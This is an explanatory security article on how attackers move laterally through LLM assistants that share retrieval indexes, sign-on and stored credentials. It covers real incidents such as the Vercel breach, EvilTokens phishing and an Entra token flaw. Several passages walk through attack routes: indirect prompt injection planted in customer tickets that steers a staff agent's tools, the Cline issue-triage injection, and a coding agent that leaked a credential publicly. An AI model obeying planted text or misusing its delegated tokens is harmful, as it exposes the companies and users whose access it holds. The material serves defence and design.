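# Lateral movement and shared infrastructure in LLM systems with retrieval and identity components

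## The parts of the system and what lateral movement means

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat assistants, answer from what they learned in training and the text supplied with a question. Companies that want answers about their own business therefore connect the models to their records. For example, a customer-support assistant looks up old tickets before it replies, and an assistant for staff searches contracts, reads email and changes entries in the customer database.

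A retrieval system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An identity system determines who is asking and which documents and programs that person, or software acting for them, may use. Both cost money to run, and companies tend to share them. Several assistants may search one index, sign people in through one service and rely on the same stored keys. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) lists cost pressures that require shared infrastructure among the ordinary conditions of enterprise use, along with strict access rules and customers whose data differ widely.

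An attacker who gets into one weak part of a system, such as a public chatbot, can use whatever it shares with other parts to reach systems the chatbot was never meant to access. Security engineers call this lateral movement, a term much older than LLM chatbots.

### Lateral movement in ordinary networks

The usual reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American not-for-profit MITRE has published since 2015. It groups these methods, called "techniques", by "tactic", which is what the attacker wants at some stage of an intrusion, such as a first foothold or a way to get data out. Lateral movement is one of fifteen tactics. MITRE describes it as entering and controlling remote systems on a network, and notes that reaching the real target often means passing through several systems and accounts. An intruder may start on a machine that isn't the target only because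 its owner clicked on a link.

Some of the nine techniques under this heading exploit software flaws, but much of the rest consists of logging in. All eight kinds of remote log-in on the list, from remote desktops to cloud services, start from a valid account. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) explains that an intruder with a real credential (a password, a key or anything else that proves identity or grants access) can do without malware, and so is harder to spot. If permissions overlap, so that one account works on several systems, the intruder can use it to move between them. The hacking group menuPass used accounts that service providers shared with their clients to move between the two environments. Attackers also relied on real credentials in the AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, using ones they had harvested to get into internal databases and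 other services.

A program that works for a user usually carries an access token, a string that a service accepts in place of the password for a limited range of actions and a limited time. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* explains why tokens are useful to attackers. A stolen token can bypass a second factor, such as a code on a phone, because the token is used after log-in. It may still work after the user changes the password, and the attacker's requests can look much like the application's normal traffic. An attacker with a token for someone's main mailbox can also get into other accounts by asking those services to reset a forgotten password and reading the replies.

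Attackers can also move without logging in anywhere. In a technique MITRE calls "Taint Shared Content", they add malicious code to files on a shared drive or in a code repository, and the code runs when a colleague opens the files on another machine. If a language model reads the files, plain sentences can work in place of code.

### When the next system takes instructions from text

A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved passages as one run of text, called the context, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in the input that the model treats as instructions, against the wishes of its user or operator. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types into the chat, from indirect injection,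 in which the attacker plants text in a web page, e-mail or document that the application later retrieves. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and a single planted document can affect everyone whose application retrieves it.

If the model can only chat, the damage is limited to a bad answer. An agent can do more because it chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Its connectors, the links to mail, databases or code, hold working credentials for those services. In *AI agents as attack pivots*, Schneider (2026) argues that this creates a new class of lateral movement, alongside movement through the network and movement with stolen identities. Schneider distinguishes it from identity abuse, even though the agent's connections also rely on credentials, because the attacker never touches those credentials. The agent already has them and uses them on the attacker's behalf,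 which makes it what security engineers call a confused deputy. A defender who watches for stolen keys and odd log-ins will therefore find neither.

In practice the classes overlap, as in Schneider's main case. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed a weakness in how the coding assistant Cline handled its public issue tracker. An AI agent sorted incoming issues, and an instruction in an issue's title could make it run a command that planted code in a cache the build system reused. That code could then steal the token for publishing Cline's package. Eight days after the disclosure, somebody used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version, and a corrected version replaced it about eight hours later. Public information does not establish that the intruder took Khan's whole route, though Schneider thinks it very likely. If so, the attack used both a misdirected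 agent and a conventional stolen credential.

Brodt and colleagues collected thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked lateral movement in eleven of them, none from 2023. Most of the eleven are researchers' demonstrations, so they are better evidence that the routes work than of how often criminals use them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the counterpart of ATT&CK for AI systems, has had its own lateral movement tactic since October 2025. The entry lists vector databases, the stores behind most RAG search, among an intruder's possible targets. According to the entry, agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

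### One question, step by step

Whether an injected sentence does harm depends on whose authority the software uses when it acts, and that can change several times while it answers one question.

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what they may do. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute, defines authentication more precisely as proof that a person controls the password, device or other authenticator that belongs to an account. An identity provider handles authentication for many applications by checking the user and sending each application a statement confirming their identity. Single sign-on, in which one account opens many applications, generally works this way. A program can also have its own identity through a service account, which works whether or not anyone is signed in.

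Suppose a support worker asks the staff assistant, "Has Ms Okafor's refund gone out? If not, write to her and apologise." In designs like those in Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* and AWS's *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations*, with a mail tool added, the request passes through the system roughly as follows.

1. Sign-in. The identity provider checks the worker and issues a token. The application passes the question and the token to the orchestrator, an ordinary program that runs the search and calls the model. So far everything happens in the worker's name.

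2. Embedding. The orchestrator has an embedding model turn the question into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get nearby lists, so that "refund" lands close to "money back". This call normally runs under the application's own service account, and the numbers carry no trace of who asked.

3. Search. The vector store, a database that keeps passages together with their embeddings, returns the passages closest to the question. Designs part ways here. Some orchestrators search with a service account that can read the whole store. Others trade the worker's token for a separate one that the search service accepts, as in Microsoft's GPT-RAG software, and the store can then check the worker's own rights.

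4. Assembly of the context. The orchestrator joins the operator's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages, again under its own identity. A passage from a customer and a passage from the finance director are now both just text. This is the last chance to take out anything the worker may not see.

5. Model output. The orchestrator sends the context to the model. In a typical RAG application, according to Journey of the Geek's *Defender for AI and User Context*, a practitioner's blog post, it does this under the application's identity and not the worker's. The model returns text, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool.

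6. Tool call. The model requests an e-mail to Ms Okafor, and the orchestrator sends it with whatever credential the mail connector holds. That may be a token that covers this worker's mailbox and nothing else. But in many implementations, Microsoft reports, agents reach back-end systems through a shared service account, and the rules those systems apply to individual users then have no effect.

The system can enforce the worker's permissions only if the worker's identity is passed along with each request in the chain. Microsoft makes this a design rule so that the orchestrator or the data store can tell who the user is. The model doesn't authorize anything, and AWS advises companies to assume that anything in the prompt could be returned to the person asking.

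A permission error does less harm in an ordinary search engine than in a RAG assistant. The search engine returns links, and the source checks the reader's permission when the reader clicks, whereas the assistant returns the content itself. In AWS's worked example, Bob, an employee on the sales team and Project A, asks about the status of "my project". A filter on confidentiality labels holds back Project B, but the search still returns passages on Project A and Project C, with close relevance scores of 0.56 and 0.52. Bob has no right to see Project C. Before sending anything to the model, the application catches the error by comparing each passage's location with the folders Bob may open.

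There is still little official guidance on this. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, or how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The paper puts RAG outside the project's scope, which is unfortunate because retrieval is one of the main ways that untrusted text enters the system. The project was still soliciting comments in November 2026, according to *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page at NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge.

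### An example company

The connections are easier to follow in a concrete case. Take a fictional company with eight components.

| Component | What it does or holds | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | Answers customers on the website | Reads the vector store and can write to it |
| Shared vector store | Keeps company documents and customers' tickets as searchable passages | Nothing; it only answers queries |
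| Staff assistant | Answers employees and acts for them | Reads the vector store; holds tokens for the mailbox, customer database, code repository and ticket archive |
| Mailbox | The support team's mail | Nothing further |
| Customer database | Names, orders and payments | Nothing further |
| Code repository | The company's software | Nothing further |
| Ticket archive | Old tickets | Nothing itself, but one ticket contains a key to the cloud account |
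| Cloud account | The company's servers and backups | Nothing further |

The public assistant doesn't need to write to the store. It can because it shares a service account with the program that adds new tickets to the index, and the company gave that account both read and write access. Years ago, an engineer made the common mistake of pasting the key into a ticket while fixing a customer's problem. The ticket is older than the index, so the only copy is in the archive. Staff sign in to all of these systems through one identity provider.

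Text can pass from the public assistant into the store and from the store into the staff assistant's context, and the staff assistant can open the archive that contains the key. The company's network diagram, however, shows no connection between the public assistant and the cloud account. An attacker's reach is the set of systems that the attacker can come to read, change or direct from a given starting point. Here it may extend from the chat window on the website to the company's servers. This requires the search to select the planted text and the model to obey it, and neither is certain.

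### Where an attacker can start

The easiest way for an attacker to start is to submit text, for example by opening a customer ticket, which the company's own software then indexes. The attacker needs no stolen password or software flaw, but has little control over what happens next. Brodt and colleagues list attacks that came in through e-mails, calendar invitations, GitHub issues, a Jira ticket and a web form for sales leads, so almost any field that a business lets strangers fill in may work. In the example company, both assistants can retrieve the ticket, but the public one can give an attacker access only to the store, while the staff one also holds four tokens.

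An attacker who controls a component can do much more than one who has to persuade a model. Someone who runs their own code on the public assistant's server has the service account, and can write any number of passages directly into the store and watch which ones come back. They may get in through an ordinary bug. Schneider describes one in mcp-atlassian, a connector that gives agents access to the Confluence and Jira workplace services. An attacker without any log-in could use it to steal the cloud credentials that the connector's tools relied on. Prompt injection gives an attacker less access than this as long as the agent's tools are narrow. But if one of the tools runs commands, as with Cline's issue-sorting agent, an injected sentence can give the attacker control of the machine.

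The attacker may also start outside the company, with a credential held by a supplier. Suppose the staff assistant's mail connector comes from a firm that stores its customers' tokens. Anyone who steals the example company's token from that firm can read the mailbox without sending anything to either assistant. MITRE records a similar attack by the group TeamPCP, which compromised credentials associated with open-source security scanners and used them to push malicious code to everything the scanners had access to. Neither prompt filters nor patches to the company's own servers would prevent such a theft. Even if the company switched off both assistants, the stolen token would keep working until it expired or someone revoked it.

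## Shared sign-on and delegated tokens

AI tools usually access mail and files through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on an account without its password. A user can give this permission, called an OAuth grant, in seconds by clicking "Allow", and the application may keep using it for months. A stolen mail token is useful only because someone at the company once gave such a grant.

### A grant, step by step

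Suppose a support worker at the example company signs up for an AI writing tool that needs to read mail and files. The steps below follow Google's developer guide, and other large identity providers use the same standard.

1. Registration. The tool's maker has already registered the application with Google and received a client ID, which identifies the application, and a client secret, which works like its password.

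2. Request. The tool sends the worker's browser to a Google page with a list of the permissions it needs, known as scopes. Google advises developers to request each scope only when a feature needs it, but a tool can request them all at the start.

3. Sign-in and consent. Google checks the worker's password and any second factor, then shows the list. The worker clicks "Allow". The tool never receives the password.

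4. Code. Google sends the browser back to the tool with an authorization code. Other software might read the code on its way through the browser, so the tool's server has to return it to Google together with the client secret.

5. Tokens. In exchange the server gets two tokens. The access token opens the mail and files but usually lasts about an hour. The refresh token opens nothing directly; it obtains new access tokens.

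6. Later use. Whenever an access token expires, the server sends Google the refresh token and gets another. The worker doesn't have to be at the keyboard, or even remember the tool.

An access token is limited by its scope, which is the set of actions it allows, and its audience, which is the service that should accept it. For example, an application with a token for Google's calendar service can't open the user's contacts. But an application may request several scopes for several services in one token. Under *RFC 8693*, the internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, the result is every requested scope at every requested service. A tool that needs to read mail and write files, and requests "read" and "write" for both, gets four rights when it needs only two.

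A refresh token can be more useful to a thief than any single access token. According to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, Microsoft ties a refresh token to one user and one application, but not to one service. Its holder can therefore obtain access tokens for every service the grant covers. If the application runs on a server, the thief normally also needs the client secret, though an intruder on that server may well find both.

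The worker's password matters only at step 3. Neither token contains it, so changing the password cancels the grant only with providers that link the two. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default, and each use returns a new one. When users change their own passwords, Microsoft keeps the tokens of server-based applications valid. An administrator's password reset cancels those tokens if it is done in the Entra admin center, but not if it is done in the Azure portal.

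Google is stricter about applications that can read mail. *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* says that changing a password revokes both their access tokens and their refresh tokens. Winser and Chun told developers when Google announced the policy in 2016 that one mail scope among several is enough to trigger this. The writing tool would therefore lose access to files as well as mail, but the rule doesn't cover a tool that can access only files. Google also exempted applications from its own business marketplace. The common warning that OAuth tokens survive a password change is therefore true only for some grants, and a company that relies on a password reset needs to know which kind it has.

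Multi-factor authentication also happens at step 3, so it can't stop someone from using a stolen token at step 6. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which means a service accepts them from anyone who presents them. Short-lived tokens and tokens bound to one machine reduce the damage.

### Whose name the agent uses

The writing tool acts in the worker's name, but an agent may have its own identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, argues that an agent needs its own credentials, permissions and audit trail. The paper adds that one agent may alternate between working independently and working for a user.

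The staff assistant needs access to the customer database to look up Ms Okafor's payment. The company could set up this access in three ways.

| How the agent signs in | What an attacker who misdirects it can do | What the database log shows |
|---|---|---|
| With its own service account | Anything the account may do, whoever is asking | The agent, but not the person it worked for |
| With the worker's token, reused as it is | Anything the token allows in the worker's name | The worker, as if no agent were involved |
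| With a token that names both | Only what the token lets this agent do for this worker | The worker and the agent, if the database records both |

A service account suits scheduled jobs, where no user is present, and Microsoft recommends a separate agent identity for them. A service account is poorly suited to answering questions from staff because it bypasses their individual access rights.

When an agent reuses a worker's identity, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation, it is indistinguishable from the worker within the limits of the token. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), a summary of the OpenID paper, concludes that this makes forensic investigation "nearly impossible". That is too strong if the assistant keeps its own records of its actions, because investigators can compare them with the database's. But an attacker who controls the assistant's server may be able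 to delete those records. The attacker can also collect the token of everyone who uses the assistant, gaining access that over time approaches that of a service account. And if the assistant gives the same token to several connectors, a compromised connector can use it at any other service in the token's audience.

In what Jones and colleagues call delegation, the assistant exchanges the worker's token for a new one that identifies the worker as the person represented and the assistant as the party acting. The new token can be narrower than the original. In the standard's example, it works at a single back-end service and expires after one minute. Delegation is the best of the three options for the example company, though it doesn't stop prompt injection. If a planted sentence makes the assistant read every payment on file, the log will correctly record that the assistant did so for the worker,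 even though the worker never asked for it.

Support for such tokens is patchy. McGuinness (2026) points out in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the acting party across different kinds of token. Microsoft lets administrators filter sign-in logs for agents, but an agent's sign-ins may be spread over four types of log. According to EntraDiff, a site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft's central sign-in rules, called Conditional Access, evaluate the user when an agent works on a user's behalf. A rule written for the agent's identity therefore doesn't cover those requests. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent, which would at least make it clear which agent had acted.

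### From an office assistant to Vercel's customers

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, disclosed an intrusion that began with access granted to an AI tool. The tool's maker, Context.ai, had released AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents wrote documents and presentations, and users could let them act in other applications.

Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace, where it keeps mail and documents. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but Vercel's bulletin does not contradict these claims.

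In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. In April it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens. By then somebody had used one of them. Shutting down the servers had not cancelled the OAuth grants, because Google enforced them, not Context.ai.

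According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker entered one of Vercel's internal environments and began to list and decrypt customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosting platform passes to a program when it runs, and developers commonly use them for database passwords and API keys.

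How the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account is still not public. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists three possibilities: single sign-on, credentials found in the employee's mail or files, and another connected tool. The right way to prevent a repeat depends on which one the attacker used. If it was single sign-on, the Google account gave direct access to the Vercel account, and searching the mailbox for stray passwords would not have stopped the attack.

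Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody could read its value back. The attacker appears not to have obtained any variable with this mark. The mark was off by default, however, so a database password stayed readable unless the developer turned the mark on. Trend Micro describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted, but Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, is quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* as saying that Vercel encrypts all variables in storage. Rauch's account fits the bulletin, which says the attacker decrypted the variables. Encryption in storage protects against someone who steals the disks, but it did not help here because Vercel's own systems would decrypt an unmarked variable for an account with enough access.

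Vercel first said the incident affected a limited subset of customers, and later found a small number of additional accounts. It hasn't published a total. It also found a few compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the incident. Vercel checked the software packages it publishes with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies, and found no tampering. It closed the incident on October 16, 2026. Because a key copied from Vercel opens another company's service, Vercel warned customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, would not make its keys safe, and that they had to replace the keys first.

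Early accounts of the timing were badly wrong. Trend Micro (2026) first reported that the attacker reached the employee's Google account between late 2024 and early 2025, and listed this as confirmed in a table. On April 21, Trend Micro moved the start of the intrusion to February 2026, cut its reported length from 22 months to about two, and withdrew wording that had overstated how many customers were exposed. The February date comes from Hudson Rock, a firm that studies stolen credentials. It found that password-stealing malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer that month, after searches for Roblox cheats. The infection is a likely origin for the break-in, but Context.ai's statement does not mention malware.

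There is no sign of prompt injection in this chain. For the attackers, the AI product was just a place where a company with no Vercel contract kept a working token for Vercel's mail and files. Rauch strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers' own work. He based this on their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems, but a skilled team with good scripts might have shown both without AI.

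### Consent phishing

The Vercel employee chose the tool and wanted it to work, whereas in consent phishing an attacker tricks someone into approving access that serves only the attacker. The best-documented campaign of 2026 used EvilTokens, a kit that criminals rent. Cisco Talos' *ARToken* (2026) gives the price as $1,500, plus $500 a month.

EvilTokens exploits a sign-in method for televisions, printers and other devices without a proper keyboard. Normally the device displays a short code, and its owner types the code into the provider's website on a phone or computer. The provider then issues tokens to the device. In the attack, the criminals' server starts the sign-in and a phishing page shows the victim the code, perhaps as the way to open a construction bid. The victim enters the code, password and second factor on Microsoft's real site, and Microsoft issues the tokens to the criminals.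 This is consent phishing in a loose sense, because the victim approves a sign-in rather than a list of scopes for a new application, but The Hacker News (2026) uses the term for both.

The security firm Huntress saw the first case on February 19, 2026 and a surge from March 2. By March 20 it had counted more than 340 affected organizations in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany. That count includes only what Huntress could see. Three internet addresses accounted for about 84% of the activity, which suggests that a small, central operation was behind many differently worded messages. Paubox's *AI phishing campaign compromises hundreds of Microsoft organizations* (2026) quotes Tanmay Ganacharya, Microsoft's vice president of security research, on hundreds of compromises a day, though those may not all involve the same kit.

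Huntress also reported a 1,380% increase in device-code phishing between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Huntress Reports 1,380% Surge in AI-Powered Device Code Phishing* (2026). The increase is hard to interpret without the starting number, which may have been small. The first wave has since subsided. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) reports that a second wave began in April from a different hosting company and was also declining by July, when Huntress recorded 26 critical incidents in just over three weeks.

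A single approval can give an attacker access to much more than a mailbox. *EvilTokens ramps up device code phishing targeting Microsoft 365 users* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes researchers at the security firm Sekoia, who describe how an attacker can use the stolen refresh token to register a new device with the victim's organization. The attacker then obtains a primary refresh token, which signs that device in to the organization's Microsoft 365 applications without further prompts, just as single sign-on normally does for a legitimate user's device.

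The sources disagree on whether resetting the victim's password ends the intrusion. Huntress and The Hacker News report that the stolen tokens survive a reset. Cisco Talos examined the code of a closely related control panel and found that its makers expected ordinary refresh tokens to stop working after a reset, and advertised the primary token as a way around this. Microsoft's rules support Talos's finding when the victim signed in with a password and the token does not belong to a server-based application. Whether a reset works may therefore depend on how quickly it is done. Revoking every token and checking for unrecognised devices is safer than relying on a reset.

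The Hacker News article also argues that AI tools have made these attacks easier, because every new agent or add-on brings another consent screen and people stop reading them. A company that sells protection against such grants contributed the article, which gives no figures. The argument is still plausible, and "Allow All" at Vercel is at least one example. The article's other point, that separate grants combine in one account, is easier to check. One employee may connect a meeting summarizer to the mailbox, a writing assistant to the shared drive and a sales tool to the customer database. Somebody may have judged each grant reasonable, but nobody approved the combination.

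### When the identity provider itself fails

The identity provider worked as designed in all these cases, but in July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Microsoft's. Entra ID, the identity provider behind Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud, gives each customer organization its own tenant, a separate directory of users, devices and applications. Mollema (2025) recounts in *One Token to rule them all* that anyone with a test tenant could have taken control of almost any other tenant in the world.

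Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with one another. Exchange, the mail service, would obtain a signed actor token and attach it to an unsigned statement that named the user. Because that statement was unsigned, one actor token could be used to impersonate any user for 24 hours, which was dangerous even within a single tenant. The Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for reading and changing the directory, also failed to check that the token came from the user's tenant. Mollema changed the tenant identifier in a test, expecting a refusal, and the API accepted the request.

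An attacker could have acted as a Global Admin, the role with full control of a tenant, and then opened mail, documents and cloud servers. Conditional Access did not apply to these tokens, so no customer setting would have helped. The attacker could also have spread to other tenants through guest accounts. When an organization invites an outside consultant, its directory stores an identifier that also belongs to the consultant's account in their home tenant, and the flaw let an attacker use that identifier to enter the home tenant. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have gathered what was needed to compromise most tenants within minutes. This estimate is a calculation, since Mollema tested the individual steps only on test tenants.

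Victims would have seen little evidence of an attack, because Microsoft did not log when actor tokens were issued, and reading the directory through the old interface left no trace. Changes to the directory were usually logged, but the entry would name a genuine administrator, and the only unusual detail would be Exchange's display name.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft added further restrictions in August and on September 4 published a notice for CVE-2025-55241, which The Stack (2025) called bare-bones. The flaw was rated 9 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft told Mollema that its internal records showed no abuse. Customers have to take this largely on trust, because an attacker who only read the directory would have left no trace they could examine.

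In the example company, such a flaw would have opened all the systems that staff sign in to, including those that neither assistant can use. Limits on the assistants, however careful, would not have prevented this.

### The case for one front door

A single identity provider lets an administrator set a rule once, so the company shouldn't conclude that every system needs its own log-in. Huntress' *Railway. LSHIY. Different Auth Flows, but the Same Lesson We Keep Skipping* (2026) points out that one Conditional Access policy blocking device-code sign-in would have defeated the EvilTokens method, however convincing the message. Even if the victim typed in the code, nothing would happen. A company can also require an administrator's approval before an outside application gets broad access, which might have stopped the grant at Vercel.

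Revocation is easier too. Revoking all of a user's refresh tokens in Entra covers every kind Microsoft lists, including those of server-based applications. Signing the user out everywhere ends browser sessions but leaves the tokens valid. Microsoft warns that even full revocation may take a while to work, because an access token already issued can remain valid until it expires. An hour's delay is still better than searching a dozen separate systems for accounts that someone may have forgotten.

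A mistake in a central rule, however, applies everywhere the rule does. Huntress describes a second campaign in 2026 in which attackers made 81 million log-in attempts through an outdated method that takes a name and password directly. They got into 78 accounts at 64 organizations. Of those accounts, 55 belonged to organizations with active policies that required multi-factor authentication, but the policies had gaps. Some covered only certain applications or groups of users. One organization had a policy called "Block Azure CLI", after the command-line program the attackers imitated, but the policy didn't block that program. Huntress sells a service that manages such policies, so it has reason to stress how often customers get them wrong, but the failures it lists are specific and ordinary.

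On this evidence, central sign-on is still the better choice. The Entra flaw could have done enormous damage but has no known victims. Phishing and badly configured log-ins had hundreds of victims within a few months, and a central policy can stop both. But an identity provider can revoke only what it controls. If the example company disabled every account and cancelled every token it had issued, the cloud key in the old support ticket would still work.

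## Stored and reused credentials

The cloud key in the example company's old ticket is an API key, a string that a program sends with its requests to prove that it may use a service. Many API keys never expire and keep working after the employee who created them leaves. An LLM system usually needs several, such as one for the model provider, one for the vector store and one for each connector that doesn't use OAuth. A thief can use any copy of a key, so the key's security depends on the least protected place where it is stored.

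### Where secrets collect

| Place | How a secret gets there | Who may be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | A developer writes the key in so that the program can start | Anyone with a copy of the code |
| Environment variables | The hosting platform passes the key to the program | Any code that runs inside the program |
| Connector databases | A user approves access or types in a key, and the connector's maker stores it | The maker's servers and some of its staff |
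| Caches | A service keeps a copy so that it needn't look the key up each time | Any program that can query the cache |
| Logs | A program records a whole request with the key inside | Developers, support staff and monitoring suppliers |
| Prompts | A user pastes in a key, or an agent reads one from a file | The model provider and any reseller in between |
| Indexed documents | Somebody once pasted a key into a ticket or report | Everyone whose searches can return the passage |

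Engineers deliberately store secrets in configuration files, environment variables and connector databases. Secrets also end up in logs, prompts and indexed documents by accident, and the people who run those systems may not know they are storing any.

Coding agents have added a new way for secrets to get into configuration files. Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it runs a command, and if the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password the command contains. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, an application security vendor, found such files in 103,617 public repositories and secrets in 1,994 of them, about 2%. The 2,539 secrets included a production database password and an administrator's cloud key. Scanning tools often miss these secrets because the tools look for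 the typical format of a key, and a password in a command can be any ordinary word.

Logs can expose API keys that a company has otherwise handled carefully. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an organization's requests to many model providers. In March, LiteLLM (2026) reported that some customers' custom safety filters returned the entire request, which the gateway then logged with the API key in plain text. Administrators could read the key in the spending records, and anyone with access to the company's tracing system could read it there.

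A key included in a prompt is sent outside the company. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing decoy links and credentials. No legitimate system would use a decoy, so any attempt to use one meant that somebody had seen the prompt. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, data leaked from at least three providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred decoy keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), tested some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them.

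Five of the decoys turned up in an intrusion at Together AI, which runs models for other companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's coding agents published a credential in a public repository. The credential gave access to a private collection of customers' prompts the company kept for software testing. An intruder downloaded the prompts, searched them for credentials and tried the ones they found. In November 2026, Together AI was still checking whether any of the credentials were real.

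The data behind a RAG system can also contain valid credentials. The cloud security firm Sysdig describes an attacker who found some in publicly readable AWS storage that held RAG data. The attacker used them to enter the victim's AWS account, gained more privileges and moved across 19 identities within it. Because the attacker could read the files directly, the attack didn't require a chatbot or prompt injection.

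Thieves can try a stolen key almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes thieves who used six rented servers to take 53 decoy AWS keys from a set of trap machines over six days. They tried each key on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, within ten seconds of taking it. A company that notices a leaked key an hour later should assume somebody has already tried it.

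### Leaks from agent skills

Many agents get new abilities from skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that anyone can publish. A skill usually runs with the agent's access to files and environment variables, including any keys stored there. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills expose those keys.

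The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, and searched their instructions and code for risky handling of credentials. This left 3,156 candidates. They ran each one with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with mock credentials, three times normally and three times with a hostile instruction in the content it processed, and recorded network traffic, file changes and printed output. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and compared each one's behavior with its description.

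They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, which suggests about 5,200 in the whole marketplace. Careless developers wrote 437 of them, and the other 83 were malicious. Debug logging, in which a script prints its internal values for the developer to check, accounted for 1,007 flaws. That is 73.5% of the 1,371 flaws caused by carelessness and 59% of all 1,708, including those in malicious skills.

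Printing a token on the user's own screen is a minor lapse in an ordinary program but a more serious one in an agent, because the agent's software adds whatever a script prints to the model's context. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token. Anyone who could question that agent, or plant text for it to read, might then get the model to repeat the tokens.

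Developers had also written credentials directly into the files of 107 skills, which accounted for another 249 flaws. In about 72% of these cases, the project's history mentioned an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that such assistants spread the practice, but this can't be established without knowing how often assistants are mentioned in the histories of skills without hard-coded credentials.

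In the study's tests, 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) exposed mock credentials while running. The other 54 had keys in their published files but didn't leak any while running. The result shows how readily a flawed skill exposes the keys it can use. The abstract's statement that 89.6% of leaked credentials are immediately exploitable is easy to misread, because the tests didn't measure how many live keys a thief could have used.

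After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases, but the credentials remained in more than 50 forks (copies of a project that other people maintain). As with the keys copied from Vercel, the owner has to revoke the credentials, not just delete them.

### One key in many places, many keys in one place

Companies reuse the same credential across several components and store many different credentials together. The example company does both. Its public assistant and indexing program share a service account, and its staff assistant holds four separate tokens.

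As a rough illustration, suppose that each component has a 2% chance of leaking its secrets in a given year, independently of the others. If five components use the same key, the chance that the key leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and the thief gets everything the key opens. If five different keys are kept in one store with the same 2% chance of a leak, the company is much less likely to lose any of them, but a leak would probably expose all five. The store is also a more attractive target, so its true risk may be higher than 2%.

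Reused and stored credentials also need different remedies. A company can end reuse by giving each component its own key with only the rights it needs. The company can then tell from the logs which component made each request, and can revoke one key without stopping everything else. Separate keys don't make a store safer if they are all kept in it. To protect the store, the company has to limit which programs can read it and keep a list of its contents so that somebody can revoke them quickly.

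Gateways are a common place to store credentials. Wiz, a cloud security vendor, points out in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that a LiteLLM gateway can hold keys for every model provider it sends requests to. Anyone who controls the gateway can take all of those keys.

### One secret for every ServiceNow customer

The same credential can be reused across unrelated companies. ServiceNow, whose software handles support requests inside large organizations, shipped the same secret to all customers of one of its AI products. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni discovered this and related flaws, known together as CVE-2025-12420.

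ServiceNow's chatbot accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack, and each program identifies itself with a fixed secret. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it used the same secret for them in every customer's installation. Anyone who learned that secret could send messages to the chatbot of any customer that had these connections active.

The secret alone was of little use to an attacker, because the chatbot still treated the sender as an outsider. But the new connections also matched senders to employees by e-mail address, without requiring a password or a second factor. An attacker who had the secret and knew an administrator's address could therefore write to the chatbot as that administrator. The attacker did not receive the replies, and AppOmni considered the risk fairly small at this stage.

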